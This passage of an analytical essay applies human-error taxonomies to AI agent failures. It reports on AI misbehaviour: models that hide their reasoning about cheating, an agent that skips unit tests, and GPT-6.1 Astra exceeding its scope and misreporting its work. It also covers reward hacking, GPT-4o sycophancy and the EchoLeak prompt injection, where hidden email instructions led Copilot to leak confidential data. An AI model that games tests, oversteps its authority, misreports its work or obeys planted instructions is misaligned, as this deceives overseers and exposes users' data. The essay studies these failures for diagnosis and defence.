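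The table's difficulties suggest a more general argument against using these labels for agents:

1. To tell a slip from a mistake, an investigator must know what the actor intended, independently of what the actor did.
2. For an agent, the only direct evidence of an intention is text that it wrote, either an explicit plan or a reasoning trace.
3. That text may not reflect what actually produced the action.
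4. Therefore it may be impossible to decide whether an agent's error was a slip or a mistake.

Panko similarly questions applying Rasmussen's levels to someone's finished spreadsheet, because assigning a level normally requires hearing the person think aloud. Norman, Reason and Rasmussen designed their categories for researchers who watch someone work. An agent's trajectory is better evidence than a finished spreadsheet because it preserves the order of the steps, and a reasoning trace looks a lot like thinking aloud.

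The third premise concerns how far anyone can trust that resemblance. Ezell and colleagues' examples of models that learned to hide their reasoning about cheating show that training can break the link between trace and action. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), by security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, adds that models can invent plausible explanations for their errors when someone asks them to double-check. A coder who reads one trace from one failed run can't tell whether it is faithful, though neither point shows that traces are usually unfaithful.

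People also misreport their own reasons, so investigators use other evidence. The bus driver's account was believable partly because he usually drove that route in a lower bus. The argument's weak point is therefore the step from "no direct evidence" to "undecidable". There are at least three ways to work around the lack of direct evidence.

A coder can use the labels only to describe behavior, so that "slip" means any action that departs from the plan written in the trajectory, whatever the cause. This works for "Hi Alex" but not for cases where the agent wrote no plan, and the coder can no longer claim that research on human slips applies.

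Another option is to code only phenotypes. Bi and colleagues do this in part, sorting failures by where they appear in the trajectory. Their control-flow group, for example, consists of looping on a step, stopping too early and failing to stop, all of which a coder can see in the record. However, many agent tasks have several correct routes, so an apparent omission may only be a departure from the route the coder had in mind. Reason's account of omissions also showed that the missing step alone doesn't identify the remedy.

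Researchers can also supply a correct plan in the input. If the model can perform each step in isolation, any departure from the plan counts as an execution failure, and researchers can classify it without consulting the reasoning trace.

### Giving the model the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran this experiment with a deliberately simple task. The model's input contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word k_t, looked up its number D[k_t] and added it to a running total:

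S_t = S_{t−1} + D[k_t], with S_0 = 0

The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge required. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were nearly perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

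Longer tasks are less likely to be completed without error even if a model's accuracy at each step stays constant. If that accuracy is p and the model never corrects itself, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, this probability falls to one half after about 69 steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors were not counted again.

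They then tested two explanations by rewriting the model's history. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect over 100 turns on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, they tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

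The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. With thinking mode on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may explain this, because it trained them to succeed at tasks and not just to continue text. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. For models without thinking mode, asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting old turns from their history helped.

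These experiments show that a model can have the right plan and the necessary knowledge and still fail in execution, so the answer to Reason's second question can be "no" for a model. They also show that the psychology behind the word "slip" doesn't carry over. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task with practice, whereas these models got worse during the run. Cleaning up the history or allowing reasoning before each answer helped, but neither remedy follows from the study of absent-minded people.

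The task is artificial, and in real tasks a model can often notice and undo an error. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping and simulated household tasks.

### A counter that follows the text

The running total combines a lookup, an addition and a value that the model must carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored such components separately. The model had to number each record in a ledger of 400, copy its code, add two integers, and flag any code that had appeared earlier. The main tests used Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, in 20 runs on each of two machines.

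The numbering had no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the numbering failed in all 20 runs on both machines. The effect on copying and adding was too small to distinguish from zero, though the data can't rule out a moderate increase in errors.

This looks like a lapse. Reason describes people who lose their place in a routine after an interruption and then repeat or skip a step. To test what the count depended on, Serval changed one of the model's earlier numbers by 10, without adding any irrelevant text. In all 20 runs the model continued counting from the false number. When a reminder of the true number preceded each record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. So the model relied on the last number in the text, whether or not it was true. Serval cautions that several mechanisms could produce this behavior,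 but an analyst can explain it without assuming that the model forgot anything.

The experiments also help separate good reminders from bad ones. With irrelevant text before every record, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in none when an exact reminder of the count came before each record, but in 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable, and the count never recovered in 5 of the 15 runs where Serval could assess it. Repeating the task's rules before every record, a natural aid for a forgetful person, went badly. Every run with repeated rules contained an error in recognizing duplicates within 25 steps, although there were only 8 such runs on one machine and 4 on the other.

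A written checklist can therefore help or hurt an agent, depending on what it contains. Stating the current position worked better here than restating the instructions. Serval's script had the true count. A harness could keep a simple count too, but it may not have such a reliable source for something like which colleagues have already replied.

Serval's first scoring method gave each line only one label, chosen in a fixed order of priority. If the count was wrong, any arithmetic error on the same line went unrecorded. After an outside review, Serval rescored every component separately. Any scheme that allows only one label per failure, including a forced choice between slip and mistake, can miss errors in the same way.

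### Failures with and without a stated reason

Agents in ordinary use have to recall or invent their plans, so a test that supplies the plan covers only part of the problem. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. The model worked the switches and levers while an imaginary captain flew. It could not consult the handbook's emergency procedures, so it had to recall them. A run succeeded only if it met every goal without breaking a safety constraint. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs.

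Yuan and colleagues reviewed all 557 failed runs from four models that return their reasoning. They sorted the 1,580 failed items in these runs (unmet goals or broken safety constraints) by whether the trajectory contained a visible reason for the behavior. An agent that gives a reason for a wrong action resembles a person making a mistake, while one that omits a step without comment resembles a person making a slip or lapse.

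| Model | Success rate | Failed items without a visible reason | Failed items with one | Share with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 526 | 164 | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 241 | 157 | 39% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 109 | 152 | 58% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 114 | 117 | 51% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, unexplained failures fell by 78% and explained failures by only 29%. This suggests that better models improve mostly by making fewer slips, so mistakes make up a larger share of their remaining failures. But four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the two strongest have almost the same number of unexplained failures.

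The models' reasons support this. In four emergency scenarios, at least three of the four models gave the same kind of reason for departing from the handbook. With an engine fire in the Piper, for example, they closed a cooling flap to starve the fire of air, although the handbook requires it to be open. Yuan and colleagues then compared all 12 models on the 20 tasks from these scenarios and on 20 comparison tasks that the weakest models found equally hard. Across models, each additional percentage point of overall success went with a rise of 1.42 points on the comparison tasks but only 0.38 points on the tasks from the four scenarios. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 80% of runs on the comparison tasks and 40% of runs on the scenario tasks.

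A visible reason is an imperfect proxy for a mistake and can misclassify failures in both directions. In one run, qwen3.7-max saw an active fire warning and dismissed it as left over from a fire that was already out. This counts as a failure with a visible reason, but Reason's taxonomy classifies misread signals as slips. An agent that never mentions a required step in any run probably doesn't know about it, which would be a knowledge-based mistake without a visible reason. As with traces generally, a stated reason may also have had no influence on the action.

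The benchmark contains better evidence that doesn't depend on traces. Each model attempted each task three times. When a failed run omitted a required step, the same model had performed that step in at least one of its other two attempts 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol was 88%, though from only 25 omissions. Ignorance doesn't easily explain why a model performs a step in one run and omits it in another, although a model could occasionally perform the step by luck. Repeated attempts serve the same purpose as the bus driver's usual route, and they are much easier to arrange for an agent than for a person.

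### Whether models err like people

Safeguards designed for human error will work best on agents if agents make similar errors. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argue that they generally don't. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and may admit to not knowing. A language model's mistakes, they say, are spread more evenly across subjects, and the model is just as confident when it is wrong. They acknowledge some similarities, such as sensitivity to how a question is phrased and better recall of the beginning and end of a long document.

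The essay, from January 2025, offers no measurements, and its claim that errors are evenly spread fits the cockpit results poorly. Errors there clustered strongly on certain tasks, although a person might not have predicted which ones. Nine of the 12 models failed every run of the ten electrical-fire tasks, while eight succeeded in at least 80% of runs on the Piper's alternator failures.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared human and machine errors on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people, and the machine answers from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B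 at three levels of reasoning effort.

LeGris and colleagues started with a short program that solves a puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small edits that might reproduce a particular wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched that answer exactly. They found a matching program for about 49% of the human errors and between 52% and 63% of the machine errors. Another model then sorted these programs into seven kinds of error, with an eighth category for the rest.

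The most common error for both people and machines was "attribute misselection", in which the solver bases part of the rule on the wrong feature, for example by recoloring the rightmost shape when the rule concerns the least common one. It accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 43% to 64% of the machine errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Both groups also tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples.

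LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the programs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall. On the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. The clues were weak and scattered; for instance, machine errors more often involved unnecessary arithmetic, and human errors more often skipped a drawing or coloring step.

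The study supports the use of common categories for mistakes but provides little evidence about slips. Before the comparison, LeGris and colleagues filtered the human data to keep answers that probably came from a misunderstanding of the rule, which removed most procedural errors, such as filling in the wrong cell. The evidence on mistakes is also limited, though this matters less for Reason's distinction. About half of the errors had no matching program, and the classifiers saw only counts of operations, so they could have missed a subtler difference.

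It is also compatible with part of Schneier and Sanders's argument. People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their per-puzzle success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A reviewer who checks an agent's work most carefully where a person would struggle may therefore look for mistakes in the wrong places, even if they would recognize those mistakes on sight.

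### Attention, practice and reasoning time

Rasmussen's levels depend on the facts that people have limited attention and that practice makes a task automatic, which frees attention for other things. Together these explain why absent-mindedness, which Reason calls "the penalty we pay for being skilled", causes slips mainly in familiar tasks and surroundings.

A model's direct answers are somewhat like the skill level, and its extended reasoning is somewhat like the knowledge level. Sinha and colleagues found that large models from 2025 could carry out no more than about six lookups and additions in one turn when they had to answer immediately, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. Reason's general principle of human error is that when a mental process is incompletely specified, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This also sounds a lot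 like the explanation for self-conditioning.

However, the comparison fails in at least two ways. When people pay conscious attention to a practised action, they tend to disrupt it, and Reason advises against thinking about one's feet when running downstairs two steps at a time. But extended reasoning made models more accurate at even the simplest repeated step. People also move between levels as a task becomes familiar, whereas how long a model reasons depends largely on a setting or its training.

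Models that use extended reasoning still make errors that are not knowledge-level. All the models in AeroCopilotBench ran with thinking mode on and high reasoning effort, but 54% of the failed runs were labelled as inconsistent execution, the most common label. This mainly meant that the model omitted, without explanation, a step it had performed in another run. In the ARC study, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 25% to 72%. Attribute misselection remained the main kind of error, and its share of the remaining errors rose from 43% to 62%.

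The rule level transfers better than the other two because it assumes only that an agent has learned rules and tends to apply the familiar one. Closing the flap on a burning engine is generally sensible but wrong for that aircraft, much as a doctor might wrongly diagnose flu during a flu epidemic. The obvious remedy for both is to give whoever is acting the specific procedure. Yuan and colleagues withheld the handbook's procedures from every model, so their results don't show how many of these mistakes providing them would prevent.

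## Deliberate rule-breaking

James Reason separates violations, in which people knowingly break rules, from errors. An agent that was never given a rule can't have broken it on purpose. When an agent has a rule in its input and acts against it, people tend to call this "cheating" or "deception" rather than a "mistake". To classify it as a violation, an analyst has to say what it would mean for an agent to know a rule and deliberately break it.

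### Why Reason separates violations from errors

Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The people involved made ordinary errors, including a slip that let the reactor's power fall too low. But the operators also shut down one safety system after another to complete an electrical test. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), Reason describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent" departures from safety rules. Except in cases of sabotage, the person intends to break the rule but doesn't intend the harm that occasionally follows.

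Routine violations are shortcuts that have become habits. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people wear across a park when the official paths take too long. They are common where procedures are clumsy and nobody punishes shortcuts or rewards compliance. Optimizing violations serve a personal goal unrelated to the job, such as a driver's enjoyment of speed or a sailor's relief from boredom when passing close to another ship.

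Situational violations happen when nobody can do the job within the rules. British Rail, for example, prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were so short that a shunter could connect them only when the wagons met and compressed the buffers. The shunter had to be standing between the wagons to do this, and some shunters were crushed to death every year.

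Reason separates violations from errors partly because they differ in their causes and in who commits them. Errors arise when a mental process is incompletely specified, whereas violations can arise because the rules specify too much. Organizations tend to add a prohibition after each accident, until the rules permit fewer actions than the job requires. Error rates vary little with age or sex during working life, but young men with a high opinion of their own skill are the most likely to commit violations.

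The remedies also differ, since a reminder may prevent a lapse but won't lengthen a coupling that is too short. Reason cites a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variance in violations: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity to work another way, how confident they were in their own skill, and how good the planning was. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to 67%. Reason concludes that managers should make compliance more rewarding, mainly by writing procedures that work. The 64% is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because a worker's own forecast of breaking rules could predict violations well without causing any.

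*Bending the rules* (2016), which also draws on North Sea operations, links routine violations to poor procedures and situational violations to special circumstances that procedures cover badly. Breaking a rule can also be right. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure sent workers to the galley, and most of those who complied died. Some divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. Reason therefore begins a broader classification of rule-related behavior by asking whether a good rule, a bad rule or no rule covered the task.

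Probably no rule covered the renamed account, since the analysts had to supply the prohibition themselves. Reason calls a bad outcome when no rule applies a "mistaken improvisation". Even if any employee would know not to rename an account, and a language model would have learned this from text about offices, a violation also requires the agent to have broken that rule deliberately, and the log contains no sign that it did.

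### Whose intent

Dependability theory also covers deliberate rule-breaking. Avižienis and colleagues first ask whether someone meant to cause harm. If not, they ask whether the action was deliberate. An operator who breaks a procedure without realizing how much damage this could do has introduced a deliberate, non-malicious fault, which closely resembles what Reason calls a violation.

However, their "deliberate" class includes any intended action that turns out to be wrong. A physician who applies the wrong formula intends to apply it, so that error seems to belong there too. They use "mistake" for an unintended action that the person isn't aware of, which is closer to what Reason calls a slip. Their scheme separates slips from everything else but groups mistakes, in Reason's sense, with violations. This hides the fact that the two need different remedies, since the physician needs to learn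 the right formula, while the shunter already knows the rule and needs a different coupling.

When security specialists call a failure intentional, they usually mean that an attacker intended it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, David O'Brien and others, separates intentional failures from unintended ones. Boing Boing (2019) reported that the intentional group includes backdoors that attackers plant in a model. The unintended group includes reward hacking, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking can look purposeful, but it counts as unintended because nobody attacked the system.

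This division makes sense for a security team, which has to know whether it faces an adversary. Microsoft bases its guide to triaging AI security issues on the same taxonomy and covers only the intentional half. But the division doesn't help a developer understand why an agent broke a rule when no attacker was involved.

### Tests, scope and reports

To call an agent's act a violation in Reason's sense, an analyst would have to show that the agent had the rule, could recognize when it applied, and didn't break it through a slip. The analyst can usually tell from the trajectory whether the rule was in the agent's input, but testing the other two conditions generally requires experiments.

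Training may also have rewarded a type of behavior so strongly that the model produces it whether or not a rule forbids it, a possibility Reason had no need to consider. This "trained tendency" isn't a misunderstanding of the rule, and it doesn't have to involve a decision to break the rule.

Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. A written plan is evidence against a slip, though a trace can misrepresent the agent's actual reasoning. The plan doesn't establish a violation, because training that rewards an agent for passing tests could produce both the plan and the behavior. If the instructions asked only for passing tests, the agent broke no stated rule and the specification was defective. If they also prohibited skipping tests, "violation" is accurate.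 In both cases "trained tendency" is the more useful label for the developer, because it points to what the training rewarded.

An agent that exceeds its authorized scope to finish sooner resembles Reason's violators more closely, since it takes a shortcut around a rule to reach its goal. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of such behavior. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes a model that pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

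If the limits of an agent's authority are vague, exceeding them may be a mistake about the rule. A developer could test this by making the permitted route slower and checking whether the agent exceeds its authority more often. Reason's account predicts that deliberate violations would increase, because people weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the drawbacks. An agent that had misunderstood the rule should break it about as often as before. However, training that rewards finished tasks could also make the agent more likely to take the shortcut, so an increase would be evidence against a mistake but would not distinguish a violation from a trained tendency. This ambiguity matters less because Reason's remedy suits both, which is to give the agent a permitted route that works, such as a quick way to ask for approval.

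The analogy with human violations has limits, though. Optimizing violations have no obvious counterpart in AI agents, since they depend on boredom and enjoyment. A developer also can't assume that an agent that readily breaks one rule will break others, though an employer might assume this of an overconfident worker.

Misreported work is harder to classify because an agent can also give a false report when its own record is wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and the news reports called this "deception". HyperAgent's planner, however, recorded the Matplotlib repair as tested after losing the executor's caveat, which was a mistake about the facts rather than about a rule.

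If the agent had the correct information in its input when it wrote the report, the direction of its errors helps identify their cause. A confused agent should sometimes report less than it had done. If nearly all its false reports make the work look better, the cause is probably systematic. Training that rewards convincing reports would explain this pattern without any decision to deceive, so "trained tendency" again seems the best default. To justify "violation", an analyst would need evidence that the agent had a rule about accurate reporting, had the correct facts available and did not overlook them. A harness that compares each report with the record of executed actions would catch false reports from any of these causes.

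### EchoLeak

The label "deliberate rule-breaking" is hardest to assign when an agent obeys instructions planted by an outsider. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user, and Copilot could then reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after receiving the report.

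Security and dependability engineers can easily classify EchoLeak without taking a view on what happened in the model. It is an intentional failure because an attacker planned it. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the attacker's email is a malicious external fault that exploits a vulnerability inside the system.

Ezell and colleagues found that the attacker could put text in an inbox that Copilot could read, and that the software around the model neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped the confidential information from leaving. They left open whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway.

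Public information could not show which of these happened. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, outputs and reasoning traces, and the documentation of Copilot's defenses. They call both possibilities "cognitive errors" but define the term by observable flaws in behavior, so it doesn't imply that the model has a human-like mind.

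In Reason's scheme, failing to distinguish the commands would be a recognition failure, a kind of slip. If the model identified them and complied, it would have broken a rule about whose instructions count, provided it had such a rule. This would be an odd violation, because the model would have committed it by obeying. Reason's category of "mistaken compliance" also involves obedience, but the workers he placed in it, who went to the galley on Piper Alpha, were following their employer's own procedure.

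A trained tendency could also explain EchoLeak. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may have no reliable way to rank instructions by source. Ezell and colleagues mention research on an "instruction hierarchy", in which models prioritize some sources, such as the developer's prompt, over others, such as text returned by a tool. Without such a ranking, a model could correctly process the email as an instruction and have no rule against following it, so both "mistake" and "violation" would be misleading.

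The answer affects which repairs are likely to work. Clearly marking the email as untrusted text should help a model that mistakes it for a user's request, but would help less if the model already recognizes the commands as malicious. Blocking confidential data from leaving the company would protect the data in either case.

### Consistent and varying error

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by running the same task many times. An agent that makes the same wrong choice in every run has a different problem from one that makes a different wrong choice each time, whatever anyone thinks about its intentions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January, applied a standard statistical decomposition to this question:

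error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, while variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Statisticians often estimate both by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled its behavior repeatedly, in some tests also changing the examples in its input. They define "error-incoherence" as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

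One of the versions they tested uses the Brier score, which is convenient for a small example. Let y be a list with a 1 for the right act and a 0 for every other act. Let f be the same kind of list for the act that the agent chose in one run, and let f̄ be the average of f over all runs. Then

mean of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + mean of ‖f̄ − f‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. A run with a wrong act has an error of 2, because f differs from y by 1 in two places. Ten runs could turn out as follows:

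| Ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share that varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong act every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ten different wrong acts | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 45% |
| The right act five times, five different wrong acts | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Even if the agent commits ten different wrong acts, more than half of the error still counts as consistent, because the agent consistently fails to choose the right act.

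The result also depends on how the analyst groups the acts. Suppose the ten acts each exceed the agent's authority in a different way. If the analyst records only whether the agent stayed within its authority, all ten runs have the same outcome and the varying share falls from 45% to 0%. The method therefore still needs a taxonomy, because someone must first decide which acts count as the same.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-relevant behavior. The varying share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question or task, the longer ones still had a larger varying share, although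 their accuracy was similar.

On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is often impractical for agents, because they can't average actions such as payments or reset the world after each attempt.

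Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their experiments provide little evidence about test-gaming. In the software tasks, they measured error by which unit tests the agent's code failed, so code that passed every test without solving the problem would have had an error of zero.

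They account for test-gaming by dividing bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. If training rewarded an agent for passing tests by any means, test-gaming belongs in the second part. They believe this part was small in their own tasks but worry that it would dominate in badly specified tasks as models improve.

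### Why consistency isn't purpose

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that treating the consistent part of a model's errors as its goal and the varying part as accident confuses ability with inclination. It points out that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. In a less extreme example from the cockpit tests, several models repeatedly closed the cooling flap during an engine fire. The error was consistent, but its most likely cause is wrong knowledge about that aircraft.

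Variation doesn't rule out purpose either. A person determined to get home may take a different route every evening. An agent could similarly pursue one unwanted result by different means, and its behavior would look varied to an analyst who coded only the means. The critique adds that a highly capable model might make very few errors, most of them random, and score as highly incoherent without being any less able to pursue a goal. A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, a clumsy name but one that describes only what the experiments measured.

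Some of the variation may come from the questions rather than the model. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts at those questions would then vary more. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the varying part of the error combines problems with different remedies. An agent may have lost track of relevant information, failed to look for it, or considered it and still acted badly. The post proposes putting the information back into the input just before the decision and, separately, prompting the agent to investigate before it acts. Failures that persist under both interventions would suggest a problem with the model's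 values. The post predicts that few would persist but reports no experiment.

These tests would also help classify rule-breaking. If an agent stops exceeding its authority when the rule appears just before the action, it had probably lost track of the rule, so "violation" would be the wrong label. The test would need a control, because Serval found that repeating rules can itself disrupt a model's work. If the agent still breaks the rule, the test rules out one kind of lapse but doesn't show that the agent broke the rule deliberately.

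### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, safety chief Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its actions and staying within scope, and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI could shelve the model without settling whether it meant to deceive anyone, because comparing how often two models misbehave requires agreed categories of behavior but not a theory of intent.

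Repairing the model also requires knowing whether its scope failures are consistent. If they vary from run to run, approval checks before risky actions may be enough. If the model consistently exceeds its authority in certain situations, OpenAI would have to find out whether the rule was unclear or the training rewarded the wrong thing. A clearer rule would help if the old one was unclear, but might do little if the training was at fault.

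Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The trade-off resembles the problem Reason found in heavily regulated workplaces, where each new prohibition makes the job harder to finish within the rules. A developer could probably eliminate most scope failures by training an agent to stop at every obstacle, so a test of rule-breaking should also measure how much permitted work the agent completes.

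## Causes behind the act: layered accident models

Reason directed his remedies for violations mostly at managers, and in the late 1980s he began to look at errors in the same way. Official reports on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger described weaknesses that had existed long before the accident. A layered accident model classifies these weaknesses as well as the final act. An investigator starts from the act and works back to the conditions in which it happened, the people who supervised the work and the organization that employed them.

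One advantage of applying layered accident models to agents is that an investigator can find a missing safeguard without deciding whether the agent's act was a slip, a mistake or a violation. But agents don't have supervisors and employers the way pilots do, so it isn't obvious what belongs in the upper layers.

### Slices and holes

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the best-known layered model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added holes. The planes reflected defense in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several safeguards between a hazard and a disaster. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese. In 2000, Reason published the version most people know.

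In that version, each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. Harm follows only if a hazard passes through holes in every slice. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by front-line workers such as pilots. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor maintenance or too little training, which exist before anyone acts wrongly. Reason originally called these latent "errors" but changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. He argued that safety managers should concentrate on latent conditions, which they can find in advance, because active failures are hard to predict.

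That argument applies to the renamed account. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would take a colleague's name, but anyone who inspected the setup beforehand could have seen that the agent had an administrator's login and that no rule limited how long it could wait.

### Working back through four levels

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that Reason's theory never defines the holes, which makes it hard to apply. They drew up a list from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from other military and civilian bodies. The result, HFACS, has four levels:

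| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | a pilot omits a checklist item |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, poor crew coordination, lack of personal readiness | the pilot is short of sleep |
| Unsafe supervision | inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | a supervisor's schedule leaves too little time for rest |
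| Organizational influences | resource management, organizational climate, operational process | the company flies more than its staffing allows |

Skill-based errors correspond roughly to slips and lapses, and decision errors to mistakes. The upper levels distinguish HFACS from the classifications of individual error. If investigators find a routine violation, for example, Shappell and Wiegmann tell them to look for the people in authority who weren't enforcing the rule.

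In January 1982 an airliner took off near Washington in icing conditions with too little thrust, stalled and fell into the Potomac River. The first officer had said that the engine instruments didn't look normal, but the captain repeatedly dismissed the warning. The unsafe act was continuing the takeoff, and the precondition was poor coordination between the two pilots. Shappell and Wiegmann also ask who paired them, since putting a domineering senior captain with a junior copilot is known to cause trouble. They suggest that the pairing may have been as much to blame as the crew. At the top level, an investigator would ask whether the company's staffing or training decisions had led to the pairing.

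The evidence is weaker for causes at higher levels of the model. Shappell and Wiegmann acknowledge that the official report on the crash didn't specifically address the pairing. The search for causes also has no natural end. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that every accident has infinitely many causes without which it wouldn't have happened, including a victim's decision to go to work that day. He advises investigators to keep to causes that someone can control. Reason himself warned in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far.

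### An adaptation for agents

In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues replaced the four levels with three kinds of factor:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the harness, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information was available.
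- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. They are closest to the incident, and the other two kinds of factor give rise to them.

One of their examples of a system factor closely resembles Wreathall's idea of a latent condition. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. If so, the update had a serious weakness even though no single decision behind it was clearly an error.

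Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four functions, following a 2017 scheme by Xing and colleagues. They illustrate each with a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, a payment service, to a web application:

| Function | What goes wrong | In the payment task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the agent doesn't detect an input or give it enough attention | it overlooks an existing endpoint (a point where the application receives requests) and plans a duplicate |
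| Understanding | it doesn't grasp what an input means for the task | it misunderstands subscription plans, so it doesn't realize that it must write code to bill customers automatically |
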